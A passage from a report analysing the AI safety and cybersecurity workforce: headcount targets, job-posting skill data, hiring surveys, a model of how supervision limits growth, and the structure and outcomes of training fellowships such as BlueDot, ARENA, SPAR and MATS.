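| 2028 | 20,900 | 5,500 |
| 2029 | 45,700 | 7,700 |
| 2030 | 100,000 | 10,800 |

At the slower rate, the field would reach 100,000 in about 2037. At the faster rate, employers would have to add about 2,400 people in 2026 and 54,000 in 2030. The 2026 increase looks manageable because Zurek expects research fellowships alone to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year, though not all of them will find jobs in the field.

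Faster growth would make supervision a problem much sooner. If a field grows 2.2 times a year and nobody leaves, more than half its staff at any moment have been there for less than a year. At 1.4 times a year, the share is under 30%. A field could cope with the faster rate if most recruits already had experience in a related profession, but if most were recent graduates, they would have few experienced colleagues to learn from.

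BlueDot Impact has not published a calculation behind the target. It claims that the gap between the speed of AI progress and the growth of the safety and security workforce is "the most dangerous mismatch of our time", which is the closest it comes to giving a reason. That might justify faster growth, but it doesn't support any particular number. BlueDot also used the same number for a different goal in a 2025 job advertisement, where it planned to train about 100,000 people a year through an introductory course by 2027. It now says it has trained just over 10,000 people in total, and someone who has taken a free course is far from being a full-time worker.

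A better-founded target would start from the tasks. Suppose 20 AI companies each needed resident teams from five evaluation organisations, and each team had six people, like METR's at Anthropic. That would take 600 evaluators, far more than exist now but less than 1% of BlueDot's target of 100,000 people. Most of the 100,000 would have to do other work, and a planner would need to know what that work was before deciding whom to train.

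A reader thought McAleese's totals were tiny beside the number of people working on climate change. McAleese replied that the Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers and the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine about 2,000, plus 3,000 people in manufacturing and logistics. He concluded that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. The reader answered that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. McAleese got his figures from ChatGPT with web search. His list also included the Apollo programme, at about 400,000 FTEs, so whether a few thousand people seems enough depends largely on which project is used for comparison.

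His examples are also mostly research projects. They might be a fair guide to how many people it takes to find out how to control an AI system, but protecting hospitals and water companies is a continuing service, and the number of staff it needs depends on the number of sites.

Whether the target can be met also depends on how AI safety work is defined. If 2% of the world's cyber workers defended against AI-enabled attacks full time, they would number about 99,000. A definition that included them would put the target within reach through retraining, with almost no newcomers. On McAleese's narrow definition, reaching 100,000 people by 2030 looks very unlikely, and there is no published argument that the world needs that many.

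### Which skills AI safety employers advertise for

80,000 Hours runs a board for jobs that it thinks could do a lot of good. Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations. Each posting has labels for the main skills it requires, and many have two or three, so the shares of postings requiring each skill add up to more than 100%.

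| Postings | Number | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,654 | Research 43%, policy 24.4%, software engineering 20.7%, operations 19.2%, information security 18.7%, management 14% |
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 48.7%, software engineering 39.2%, research 37.1% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 54.9%, research 48.2%, software engineering 23.6% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 46.6%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
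| Universities | 229 | Research 85.6%, policy 22.3%, information security 19.7% |
| Leadership posts at all employers | 349 | Management 52.4%, operations 35.5%, policy 33.8% |

Six AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek) placed 314 of the 683 information security postings on the board. Anthropic accounts for a large part of the six companies' postings, but security makes up 45.5% of its postings, close to the share for the whole group, so the high demand for security doesn't depend on one employer. Zurek points out that very few programmes train people for AI security, even though many of the companies' postings are for security roles.

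These figures also help explain the dispute over headcounts. Security makes up 18.7% of the postings but only about 3% of the technical staff McAleese counted. Rapid hiring may explain some of the difference, but 80,000 Hours evidently defines the field more broadly than McAleese does.

AISI posted 215 of the 386 advertisements from public institutions. Only 20 of the other 171 asked for software engineering, but the board doesn't show posts that nobody has funded, so other public bodies may need more engineers than this count suggests. They may lack the money to employ them, or managers who know enough about AI to write the job description. The count for law is hard to interpret for the same reasons. The board had only 44 postings with a legal label in three years, although defence against concentration of power needs lawyers.

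For leadership posts (those with words such as "head", "director" or "founder" in the title), management was by far the most common skill. Research appeared in only 8.6% and software engineering in 2.9%. This fits reports from biosecurity that people who can run large projects are especially valuable, and it suggests that a field that trains mostly researchers may not produce enough directors. Directors may still need technical knowledge, because the labels cover only the main skills. The figures for operations are somewhat too high because 80,000 Hours used the same label for strategy until mid-2024. A rough correction lowers the overall share for operations from 19.2% to about 15%.

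A more basic limitation is that one posting doesn't always mean one job. Suppose a nonprofit advertises three times for a head of operations and hires nobody, while a university advertises once for three researchers and fills all the places in a month. The board would show three postings for operations and one for research, although employers wanted one manager and three researchers. It also wouldn't show that the manager was hard to find and the researchers were easy. Some organisations never advertise, probably most often for senior posts. 80,000 Hours also chooses which jobs to list, based on its own judgment of which ones matter.

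CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a more systematic method to study jobs in AI development. It defined such jobs, built software to recognise them, and found about 1.6 million matching US advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026. If researchers first settled the argument about definitions, they could use the same method to track safety and security jobs over time, without depending on what one careers organisation chose to list.

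### Cybersecurity advertisements

Cybersecurity has much more data, but the answer isn't much clearer. According to CompTIA, CyberSeek counted 514,359 US cybersecurity job advertisements between May 2024 and April 2025, 12% more than in the year before. CyberSeek also reported a supply-to-demand ratio of 74%. Its *Cybersecurity Supply/Demand Heat Map* defines this ratio as the number of available workers compared with employers' demand.

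The ratio seems to compare workers with all cybersecurity jobs, including those already filled. NIST's *Tech help wanted US needs 466000 cybersecurity workers* explained an earlier value, 69%, as 69 workers for every 100 job openings, but it also gave 1.1 million workers and 663,434 advertisements, which is more than one worker per opening. Adding the stated gap of 466,225 to the 1.1 million workers makes about 1.57 million jobs, and the existing workers fill about 70% of them.

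A gap worked out this way can shrink without anyone being trained. By June 2024 it had fallen to 225,200, according to CompTIA's *Cybersecurity career opportunities outpace supply, new CyberSeek data reveals* (2024). The gap had shrunk by about 240,000, but the workforce had grown by only about 100,000. Most of the improvement came from employers advertising less, with postings down to nearly 470,000. The ratio then worsened from 85% to 74%. With a workforce of about 1.2 million, that would put the gap at roughly 420,000, almost double the year before, although advertisements had risen by only 12%. A change in method may explain part of the jump, but either way, one year's figure is a poor basis for a training budget.

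US employers posted 235,786 cybersecurity jobs from January to September 2026, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026). CyberSN, a staffing company, removes duplicate advertisements and sorts the rest by the work they describe. The total is the lowest in its four years of data, but 2025 was unusually strong, and the fall from 2024 is only about 4%. CyberSN's researchers couldn't tell whether employers wanted fewer people or were returning to normal after 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026).

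The mix of jobs is changing too. Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026) reports that the share for defence, which covers the engineers and analysts who run security controls, fell from 47.1% in 2023 to 41.5%, while the share for governance, risk and compliance rose from 9.4% to 14.8%. Advertisements for penetration testers, a kind of red-teamer, fell by nearly half in a year. AI may be doing more of that work, as it is in the search for software flaws, but the advertisements aren't enough to confirm this. Advertisements for AI security engineers more than tripled to about 2,400, but they make up only 1% of the total.

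Other counts show increases. CompTIA's *New tech job postings hit three year high* reports that active US advertisements for cybersecurity engineers and analysts rose 23.2% between January and April 2026. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (2026), which uses the AI Workforce Consortium's data, reports that demand across the G7 countries grew 9.5% in the six months to March. All three figures could be right, because they cover different periods, countries and job categories. New and active advertisements may also have moved in opposite directions, since the number still open can rise if employers post fewer jobs but take longer to fill them.

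None of this means that defenders have less to do. Organisations fixed a smaller share of the flaws known to be exploited in 2025 than in 2024, even though 2025 was the year in which CyberSN counted the most job advertisements.

CyberSeek has one figure that bears on how hard the jobs are to fill. Recruiting for cybersecurity takes 21% longer on average, according to CompTIA. A lack of suitable candidates could cause that, but so could background checks, security clearances or pay too low to attract good candidates.

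## What employers and job seekers say in surveys and interviews

Job advertisements show that a post is open but not why it stays open. Several organisations have asked employers and job seekers why. Most of those asking had a stake in the answer, because they run training programmes, sell certificates or were looking for work in the field themselves.

### Senior researchers who can supervise others

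MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last three months of 2025. It concluded that AI safety organisations have plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so an organisation with more money can't always hire more people.

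Employers respond by hiring very selectively. They look for people who can choose their own research questions and do useful work almost immediately. They most trust recommendations from respected colleagues who have worked with the candidate, and give little weight to ordinary academic references because professors tend to praise all their students. Fellowships help because a mentor can watch a candidate for months, but some employers said three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people, so a single programme would be unlikely to satisfy both groups.

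Internal headcount rules, rather than a lack of supervision, kept some large organisations from growing. AI companies also fill many of the jobs building safety measures into products with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. Fellowship graduates who are turned down for these jobs may have lost out to internal candidates.

Interviewees said that many technically strong candidates for governance posts didn't understand how government works, including which agencies exist and how Congress differs from the executive branch. They recommended placements in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, because people learn much of this only by doing the work. MATS held fewer governance interviews, so this finding is less certain. Training can't remove every obstacle. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that many governance posts require living in Washington or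 Brussels, and that some public institutions require citizenship or a security clearance.

Interviewees also thought AI tools were raising the standard expected of juniors. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and build on it until someone has to rewrite everything. Managers expected their organisations to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. If they are right, newcomers will have fewer posts in which to become the supervisors the field lacks.

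MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and calls the report a synthesis of impressions. It doesn't say how many interviewees held each view. It also has an interest in the subject, since employers hire its graduates and it was asking for donations when it published the report. The main finding is more credible, though, because a programme that trains mostly junior researchers gains little by announcing that employers can't absorb them.

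### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

MATS had interviewed 31 people on the same subject in early 2024 and divided researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly, connectors start new lines of research, and amplifiers manage people and projects.

| Type | Typical work | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Tests ideas within an established research programme | Highest at AI companies and organisations with fewer than ten staff | Still strong, but employers expect AI to do much of this work |
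| Connector | Links theory with experiments and opens new research directions | Low, though somewhat higher in universities | Most technical organisations expect it to rise within two years |
| Amplifier | Manages research teams and explains their work to others | Highest at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing, especially in governance |

The low demand for connectors in 2024 may understate their value, because interviews with existing employers would miss that a new connector might be very valuable as the founder of another organisation. Connectors had founded most of the small organisations to pursue an idea, and then wanted staff to help with it. One reader said that asking such organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

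MATS ranked the types by how many people of each employers wanted, which is a poor guide to how much one more person of a given type would be worth. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that managers, whom MATS counts as amplifiers, were the most important people the team was trying to hire. MATS replied that each manager lets a team take on five to ten more iterators, so a team can need far fewer managers than iterators even if it values each manager more.

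When another reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally assessed them. Its impression was that the types were still useful but that employers now wanted iterators with much better judgment about which experiments to run. Demand changed noticeably in under two years, less time than most doctorates take.

### How fast a field can train its own supervisors

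An example with invented numbers shows how supervision limits growth. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers, who each train three juniors at a time. Training takes three years, 80% of the juniors stay and become senior, and no seniors leave. After three years the field has 340 seniors, including 240 new ones, which is average growth of about 50% a year.

In general, the yearly growth factor is (1 + *n* × *s*)^(1/*t*), where *n* is the number of juniors per senior, *s* is the share who stay and become senior, and *t* is the training time in years. The table changes one assumption at a time.

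| Change | Growth a year | Seniors after six years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 times | 1,160 |
| All juniors stay | 1.59 times | 1,600 |
| Only 40% stay | 1.30 times | 480 |
| Six juniors per senior | 1.80 times | 3,360 |
| Training takes 18 months | 2.26 times | 13,360 |
| Training takes six years | 1.23 times | 340 |

Training time matters most, because people who become senior sooner also start training others sooner. Better retention helps much less, since retention can't rise above 100%. BlueDot's target requires the field to grow about 2.2 times a year. To reach that rate, the field would have to train a supervisor in about 19 months or have each senior supervise about 12 juniors at once.

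At MATS's figure of five to ten people per manager, growth would be 1.7 to 2.1 times a year. But that figure is for managing people who can already run experiments, which takes less time than teaching someone to work independently. Larger groups may also learn more slowly. If doubling the juniors from three to six lengthened training from three years to four and a half, growth would be 1.48 times a year, slightly lower than with three juniors. AI could shorten training by answering juniors' questions, or lengthen it by doing the routine work they learn from. If training took four years instead of three, growth would fall to 1.36 times a year.

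The assumption that 80% become senior is probably generous. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety. But many people who work in a field never supervise anyone. If only half the new seniors were willing and able to supervise, growth would drop to a factor of 1.30 a year.

Experienced recruits from other fields would help straight away. If 20 joined at the start, the field would have 120 supervisors instead of 100, and 408 after three years instead of 340. It would grow at the same rate but stay 20% larger. This may be feasible, because a good research manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher, but it depends on whether employers can recognise suitable people and how long those people need to learn the subject.

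### Are generalists even scarcer?

In April 2026, Kairos, which runs programmes for people entering AI safety, and Constellation, which provides a shared workplace for AI safety researchers, argued that the tightest shortage was of generalists, such as programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff and founders. They wrote that research posts attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attracted hundreds of applications but five or fewer people who met the core requirements.

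They based this on two years of running programmes, their own hiring, and about 30 conversations with senior leaders over six months. They didn't name the employers because they hadn't asked permission to disclose the results. They also used the argument to launch a three-month residency for 15 to 30 generalists, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. But people who sincerely believe in a shortage are also the most likely to start a programme to fix it.

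The figure of zero to five depends heavily on the requirements, which were commitment to the field's aims, substantial knowledge of AI safety, and general competence. Suppose 300 people apply, of whom one in five is competent enough, one in five knows the field well and one in three shares its aims. If these qualities are independent, four applicants have all three. If the employer is willing to teach recruits about AI safety, the number rises to 20. Kairos and Constellation were also thinking mainly of jobs that need more knowledge of the field than an introductory course provides, and they accepted that organisations can usually hire finance, legal and personnel staff from outside the field.

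Much therefore depends on how quickly a capable outsider can learn. A reader who does this kind of work at a think tank covering dozens of subjects said a good manager needs only two or three weeks. One of the people who made the argument replied that learning can take months and often fails, because a programme manager in a small organisation has to make strategic decisions every week.

Two career changers trying to enter AI safety found evidence for both views. They approached about 20 organisations and gathered eight accounts. In one, an organisation hired a senior professional with no experience of AI safety, who learned enough within weeks and made it much more efficient. Interviewees disagreed about research managers, and one argued that even a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research. The leader of a small research organisation said that finding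 generalists was not one of its main challenges and that a referral had resolved its most recent difficulty with operations staff.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also concludes that operations and field-building roles are hard to fill, but it relies partly on the same posts and interviews, so it is only weak independent support. It adds the plausible explanation that employers want someone both experienced and committed to the field's aims, but mostly find juniors who are committed or experienced people who are not.

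### Job seekers' experience

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes the search from a job seeker's perspective. Marais, a freelance web designer, treated her paid work as a side project for about six months. She redesigned websites for two AI safety organisations as a volunteer, took courses and attended a conference. Advisers told her that the field needed her skills, although she seldom saw them listed on job boards. By June she had some promising leads but no paid contract.

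A reader of Marais argued that if demand for generalists were so high, nobody would need months of unpaid work to find a job. On this view, the field lacks highly skilled generalists but has enough less skilled ones. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, replied that it is hard to describe that level of skill in a job advertisement. "Senior" suggests years of service, and asking for people who have already done the job excludes talented newcomers. Referrals from people he trusts solve this problem but keep him from hiring outside his own network.

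The two career changers later interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter AI safety, and seven organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in areas such as technology, law and government. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. One organisation had received 670 applications for a special-projects post, yet interviewees said some posts stayed empty for months.

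The 670 applications probably overstate how much choice the employer had. Recruiters said AI now makes applications so easy to write that some CVs match the advertisement too closely to be believable, and that some applicants can't discuss the experience they list. Estimates of the time spent on each application ranged from 30 seconds to five minutes, so reading all 670 would take about six to 56 hours. A recruiter who spends 30 seconds on a CV will struggle to judge an unfamiliar career.

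One hiring manager, however, routinely found at least 20 applicants per round who seemed ready for the next stage. This suggests that the supply of plausible candidates varies a lot between posts or employers. It doesn't directly contradict the figure of zero to five, because an applicant can get an interview without meeting every requirement.

Many of the professionals' complaints were about the hiring process. One went through eight stages, including two work tests and a trial, over eight months for a post managing a small team. Seven thought employers were too cautious, and some had heard explicitly that an organisation would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. They contrasted this caution with the field's willingness to take risks when making grants.

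These interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong, but they can't show how often it does. Most of the professionals came forward after the interviewers' first article about the difficulty of getting into the field, so people with bad experiences were probably more likely to take part. The interviewers were also trying to enter the field, and they didn't separate people who had found work from those still searching.

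### ISC2's surveys of cybersecurity staff

Cybersecurity has much larger surveys. ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* (2024) describes one by ISC2, the professional body, which surveyed 15,852 practitioners and managers in 2024. ISC2 put the world's cybersecurity workforce at 5.5 million, almost the same as the year before, and estimated that the world needed 10.2 million. The gap of about 4.7 million had grown 19% in a year, while new job advertisements were falling in countries including the US, Singapore and France.

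The way ISC2 defined the gap allowed it to grow while hiring slowed. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) explains that earlier estimates compared the existing workforce with the number of people respondents thought their organisations needed to be properly secure. The estimates therefore measured how many more staff respondents thought the threat required, not how many posts were vacant. Security staff may well be right that they need more colleagues, even if their employers haven't created the posts.

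For the latest (2025) edition, ISC2 surveyed 16,029 people online in July and August. It left out the workforce gap estimate because it now considered missing skills the bigger problem. The share reporting critical or significant skills needs rose from 44% to 59%, and 95% reported at least one skills need. AI was the most common need, at 41%, followed by cloud security at 36%.

Headcount is still a problem. Only 34% of respondents thought they had the right number of security staff, up from 30% the year before, and 4% thought they had too many. The other 62% or so thought they had too few or couldn't say. The answers about skills also depend partly on headcount, because a team with too few people is more likely to lack a particular skill and has less time to learn it. ISC2 earns some of its income from certificates and is developing one in AI security, so the shift in focus from headcount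 to skills also benefits its business.

### Critics who blame pay and hiring practice

Respondents to ISC2's own survey blamed their skills shortages on money at least as often as on a lack of candidates. While 30% said their organisation couldn't find people with the right skills, 29% said it lacked the budget to hire enough people, and a further 10% said it could find suitable people but couldn't afford them. Hiring freezes affected 39% of organisations and layoffs 24%. Computer Weekly's *Constrained budgets left security teams short-handed in 2025* (2025) also treated tight budgets as a main cause of the shortage.

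A more recent survey supports this reading. In ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* (2026), 56% of European respondents said their security team was understaffed and 55% said it was underfunded. More than half of organisations struggled to keep talented security staff, and common reasons for resigning included stress, poor pay and few chances of promotion, according to ITPro's *‘Idealistic but passive’ boards putting firms at greater risk of cyber attack* (2026). Training more people wouldn't address any of those reasons, and employers could end up paying to train staff who soon leave.

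If skilled people were very scarce and employers had money, pay should rise quickly. In ISC2's survey, 20% of respondents had no pay rise in the past year and 57% had one of between 1% and 9%, which doesn't suggest that employers are generally bidding up pay. Competition for the most senior people may be stronger. IT Brew's *CISOs who switched jobs saw larger raises this year* (2026) reports that, among heads of security in the US and Canada, 28% of those who changed employer in 2026 got a rise of at least 10%, compared with 14% of those who stayed. But people in most occupations change jobs partly to earn more, so the difference is weak evidence of a shortage. Pay can also stay flat during a shortage if boards refuse to raise budgets.

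Employers may make posts harder to fill by describing them badly. ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, said that banks and hospitals still describe the same AI security jobs very differently, and that companies lack guidance on how to advertise and fill them (Infosecurity Magazine's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026)). In ISC2's survey, 44% of security staff considered AI skills to be in high demand, but only 27% of hiring managers were prioritising them. The head of the staffing company CyberSN told Help Net Security that recruitment of security leaders can also stall when the executive who supported the post leaves.

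SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) goes furthest in rejecting the idea that there are simply too few people. In its survey of about 1,000 people, 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the right skills for today's threats, and 27% reported breaches directly tied to such gaps. SANS sells training to existing staff, the same group it says lacks skills. US job advertisements are at a four-year low, so a simple shortage of people does look doubtful. But the survey doesn't show whether training would fix the problem or whether staff already know what to do and lack the time to do it.

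### Why posts stay empty when hundreds apply

Applicants may lack the necessary skills. One AI safety organisation found that people with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did well. This explanation is most convincing for research supervisors, because learning to choose good research questions takes more than a few weeks and the field is too young for many people to have done it for long.

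Alternatively, employers may fail to recognise skills that people gained elsewhere. In the interviews with career changers, three organisations said they had trouble judging outside credentials, and nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. One person with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, had heard several times that former officials were too rigid for AI safety. Yet MATS found that governance employers wanted people with direct government experience, and pandemic defence needs people who have worked through an outbreak.

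Excessive caution is harder to prove, because waiting can be sensible. Suppose a manager can hire someone today with a 70% chance of succeeding, or keep looking for someone with a 90% chance. A successful recruit does a month's work every month, a failed one does none, and the manager doesn't replace a failure. Over the next two years, hiring today yields 16.8 months of work on average, and waiting six months yields 16.2. In this example, waiting is better only if a failed recruit takes up more than three months of colleagues' working time. If the search takes eight months, a failed recruit would have to take up more than a year of it.

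A failed hire does more damage where supervisors are scarce, so MATS's findings partly justify the caution that job seekers complain about. They justify it less for a communications manager with 20 years' experience, who needs little supervision. Much of the burden of a slow process also falls on applicants. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one post, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and the employer pays for none of it.

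Employers could test these explanations with their own records. They could have assessors mark work tests without seeing names or CVs, and include some applicants they would normally reject on the CV alone. If those applicants did as well as the others, the employer had been misreading their experience. If they did much worse, they would be more likely to lack the skills, provided the test resembled the job. Employers could check whether they hire too cautiously by comparing how recruits from short and long searches perform after a year. If both groups performed equally well, the longer searches had not found better recruits. Employers could also raise the pay for some posts to see whether low pay had been keeping qualified people from applying.

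Rejected finalists would be another useful source of evidence. If many of them went on to do well in similar posts at other AI safety organisations, the first employer had probably misjudged them or been too cautious. A small organisation hires too few people each year to learn much from its own records, so several would have to pool theirs. No such comparison seems to have been published for AI safety or biosecurity.

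## How training programmes are built and what becomes of their graduates

When employers hire on a trusted colleague's recommendation, newcomers have a strong reason to work under someone those employers know. In AI safety research, they usually get that chance through a series of training programmes. A software engineer who wants to test AI models for dangerous capabilities might take an introductory BlueDot course, then the ARENA engineering course in London, then the part-time SPAR research programme, and finally a full-time MATS fellowship.

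| Programme | Length | Format | Cost or pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot course | A few weeks part-time | Reading and online group discussion | Free |
| ARENA | Up to five weeks full-time | Programming exercises in person | Free |
| SPAR | About three months part-time | Remote research project with a mentor | Unpaid |
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks full-time, with a possible extension | Research project with a mentor, mostly in Berkeley or London | $5,000 to $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |

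### From a first course to a first job

Nadia prepares for each session of her BlueDot course by reading set texts and doing exercises, which she then discusses in a small group with a facilitator. In 2025, BlueDot Impact planned three levels of course: a two-hour introduction for anyone, longer courses for groups such as policymakers, engineers and founders, and advanced courses on particular problems. It had 400 participants in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. A course like Nadia's can teach her the main ideas and show her whether the subject suits her, but a facilitator who meets her for a few hours can't tell an employer whether she would make a good researcher.

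ARENA participants practise writing machine-learning code, mostly by working through exercises in pairs. The first week of the five-week programme is an optional review of neural networks (ARENA, 2025). The 29 people who attended in January and February 2026 rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10 (ARENA, 2026), and the 26 who attended in May and June rated theirs at 8.8 (ARENA, 2026), though these ratings don't measure how much they learned.

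Four of the 33 participants in an earlier round of the course had full-time AI safety jobs when it ended, and another 24 were applying for one or planned to, according to ARENA. Participants most often named meeting talented, like-minded people as their most valuable gain. Some alumni find engineering jobs at organisations such as METR and AISI, and others go on to another programme.

SPAR is remote and part-time, so Nadia can try research without leaving her job. A mentor sees how she handles a project with no set answer. SPAR doesn't pay stipends or need to house participants, so it can admit many people. It accepted about 300 in one round, roughly three times as many as MATS took at the time.

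Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, praised SPAR in an interview with Haimes, the host of *Into AI Safety*, but said remote programmes can't provide the same contacts as in-person ones. At an online careers fair with 300 participants, he could meet at most those 300 people, whereas if they all came to the San Francisco Bay Area, each could meet many of the researchers who work there. He thinks a stay of about three months provides much of the benefit of living in such a hub. Kidd has reason to favour in-person programmes because he runs one, and they exclude people who can't leave their families or get a visa, although MATS accepts some exceptional candidates remotely.

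MATS grew out of the first course on this route. It chose all five participants in its pilot from the Cambridge course that later became BlueDot's. It now takes about 300 fellows a year, according to MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026). For the round from 19 January to 10 April 2027, MATS (2026) offers fellows $6,400 a month, and up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical projects. Each fellow has a research manager as well as a mentor. More than 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get one. Extensions last 6 to 12 months and pay $7,680 a month.

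To get into MATS, Nadia writes two long answers and takes a 20-minute reasoning test. If she passes, she takes one or two standard assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours, and applies to particular mentors. They may interview her or set more work before ranking the applicants they want. MATS then makes offers by matching the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own. The fellowship starts more than four months after the application deadline, so Nadia needs a job or savings until then. Even if every programme accepts her the first time and she never waits between them, this route will take her about eight months, or 14 to 20 with an extension.

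A fellow's mentor can tell an employer how she chose experiments, responded to failure and worked without close supervision. In a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, MATS (2026) asked what had helped them. Better research or technical skills got 32 mentions, a stronger CV 30, professional contacts 24 and a mentor's reference 21. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni. Still, the answers suggest that a fellowship both teaches people and helps employers recognise those who are already good. Kidd gave mentors' references as one reason for alumni's success, but thought many alumni would have become strong researchers anyway.

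The choice of mentors also determines what fellows learn. To choose mentors, MATS relies on a committee of experts that Kidd modelled on the people Coefficient Giving consulted about grants. He denied that MATS simply follows its funders' wishes, and said it had chosen mentors without consulting Coefficient Giving for at least two and a half years. Even so, a small group of experts has considerable influence over what several hundred newcomers learn each year.

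### How hard it is to get a place

Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. MATS made offers to a larger share in summer 2026, about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants (5.5%), and put another 63 or so on a waiting list. AI models filtered and scored the applications, and about 600 people got as far as applying to particular mentors, according to MATS (2026). This use of AI is unusual, since most programme staff distrust it for anything beyond rejecting obvious mismatches, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports.

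A programme's acceptance rate makes the field look harder to enter than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten fellowships, which have 30 places each. Every fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants, but if nobody gets two places, 300 of the 1,000 people get in. Some people also reapply to the same programme, and about 26% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied to it before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026).

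Many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. They may have too few suitable applicants, or their selection process may overlook some. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that programmes could share the names of strong candidates they had to reject, with the candidates' permission, or let such candidates skip the first stage of selection at other programmes. This would take little effort and would spare applicants from repeating similar tests for every programme.

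### Research places and everything else

Kairos and Constellation, which argued in April that the field's most severe shortage was of generalists, expected about 20 research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. They found about seven programmes for other kinds of work, with around 300 fellows, or roughly one for every seven or eight research fellows.

The difference is large, but the totals count places rather than people, so someone who does SPAR in spring and MATS in autumn is counted twice. The division between the groups is also unclear, because the research total includes policy fellowships at think tanks, while policy placements count as non-research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found 15 to 20 governance fellowships and gave a guess in the mid-hundreds for their yearly total.

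The programmes for the 300 or so non-research fellows train journalists, communicators, founders, policy staff and organisers of university groups. Hardly any prepare people to run an organisation's operations or manage its staff. Kairos and Constellation estimated that existing programmes led to only five to ten generalists a year finding jobs in field-building. A research fellowship would probably reject a capable manager for lack of research skill, leaving her to rely on personal contacts.

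The Generator Residency, which ran from 15 June to 28 August 2026, is their attempt to fill this gap. Residents were to spend the first few weeks meeting people in the field and writing proposals, then carry out a project with its own budget and advice from experienced generalists. Afterwards, they could continue for another three months, start an organisation or hand the project to an existing one. The organisers hoped to place most job-seeking residents in full-time posts within 12 months of the residency ending, so full results won't be available before August 2027. No earlier results seem to have been published. If the residency filled all 30 places and 20 residents found full-time posts, it would at least double the number of field-building generalists who find jobs through such programmes each year.

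Shorter programmes help people decide whether to make a larger commitment. ML4Good (2026) offers free eight-day residential bootcamps, with one track for people with technical experience and another for governance, strategy and operations. That is long enough to meet possible colleagues and learn what the work involves, but too short for a mentor to judge how someone performs in a job.

### Policy placements and company fellowships

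Policy fellowships put people inside the institutions they want to influence. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays people with technical expertise to work in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The Talos Fellowship prepares people for AI policy work in the European Union through a course and, for some, a paid placement. A fellow in a congressional office learns which committee can amend a bill, whom to call about it and how little time a senator has to read a briefing. MATS's interviewees found that many technically strong candidates lacked this knowledge.

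A placement can also help an office that can't afford an AI specialist. But when the fellowship ends, the office has to find the money or lose the specialist. The office should make sure that a donor who pays the fellow's salary doesn't influence the fellow's advice.

AI companies also run fellowships, including the Anthropic Fellows Program. These can shorten the route to a job because the mentor already works for a likely employer, and the company gets to know a possible recruit over months instead of a few interviews. The fellowships help defend against concentration of power by training people who understand how the companies work, but they also add to the personal ties between outside evaluators and the companies they assess.

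### Programmes for founders

Kidd told Haimes that a researcher can impress funders with a good paper and a reference from a respected adviser, but it is unclear how a founder should earn their trust. Incubators such as Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab try to help founders, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that founders usually need credibility to enter an incubator, and that people in AI safety mostly gain credibility through research. A good organiser with no research record could therefore fail to get in. In autumn 2026, MATS (2026) added a track for founders and field-builders, along with one for biosecurity.

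BlueDot has tried two ways of recruiting founders. It first attached a $1 million fund to its AGI Strategy course, on how to steer the development of highly capable AI. Within two months the course had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier companies, and about $50 million in total. BlueDot invited a handful to in-person weeks to improve their ideas. It had given out $130,000 by then, for a tool that assesses risks for AI insurers and for work on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. This approach suited people who already had relevant expertise and an idea.

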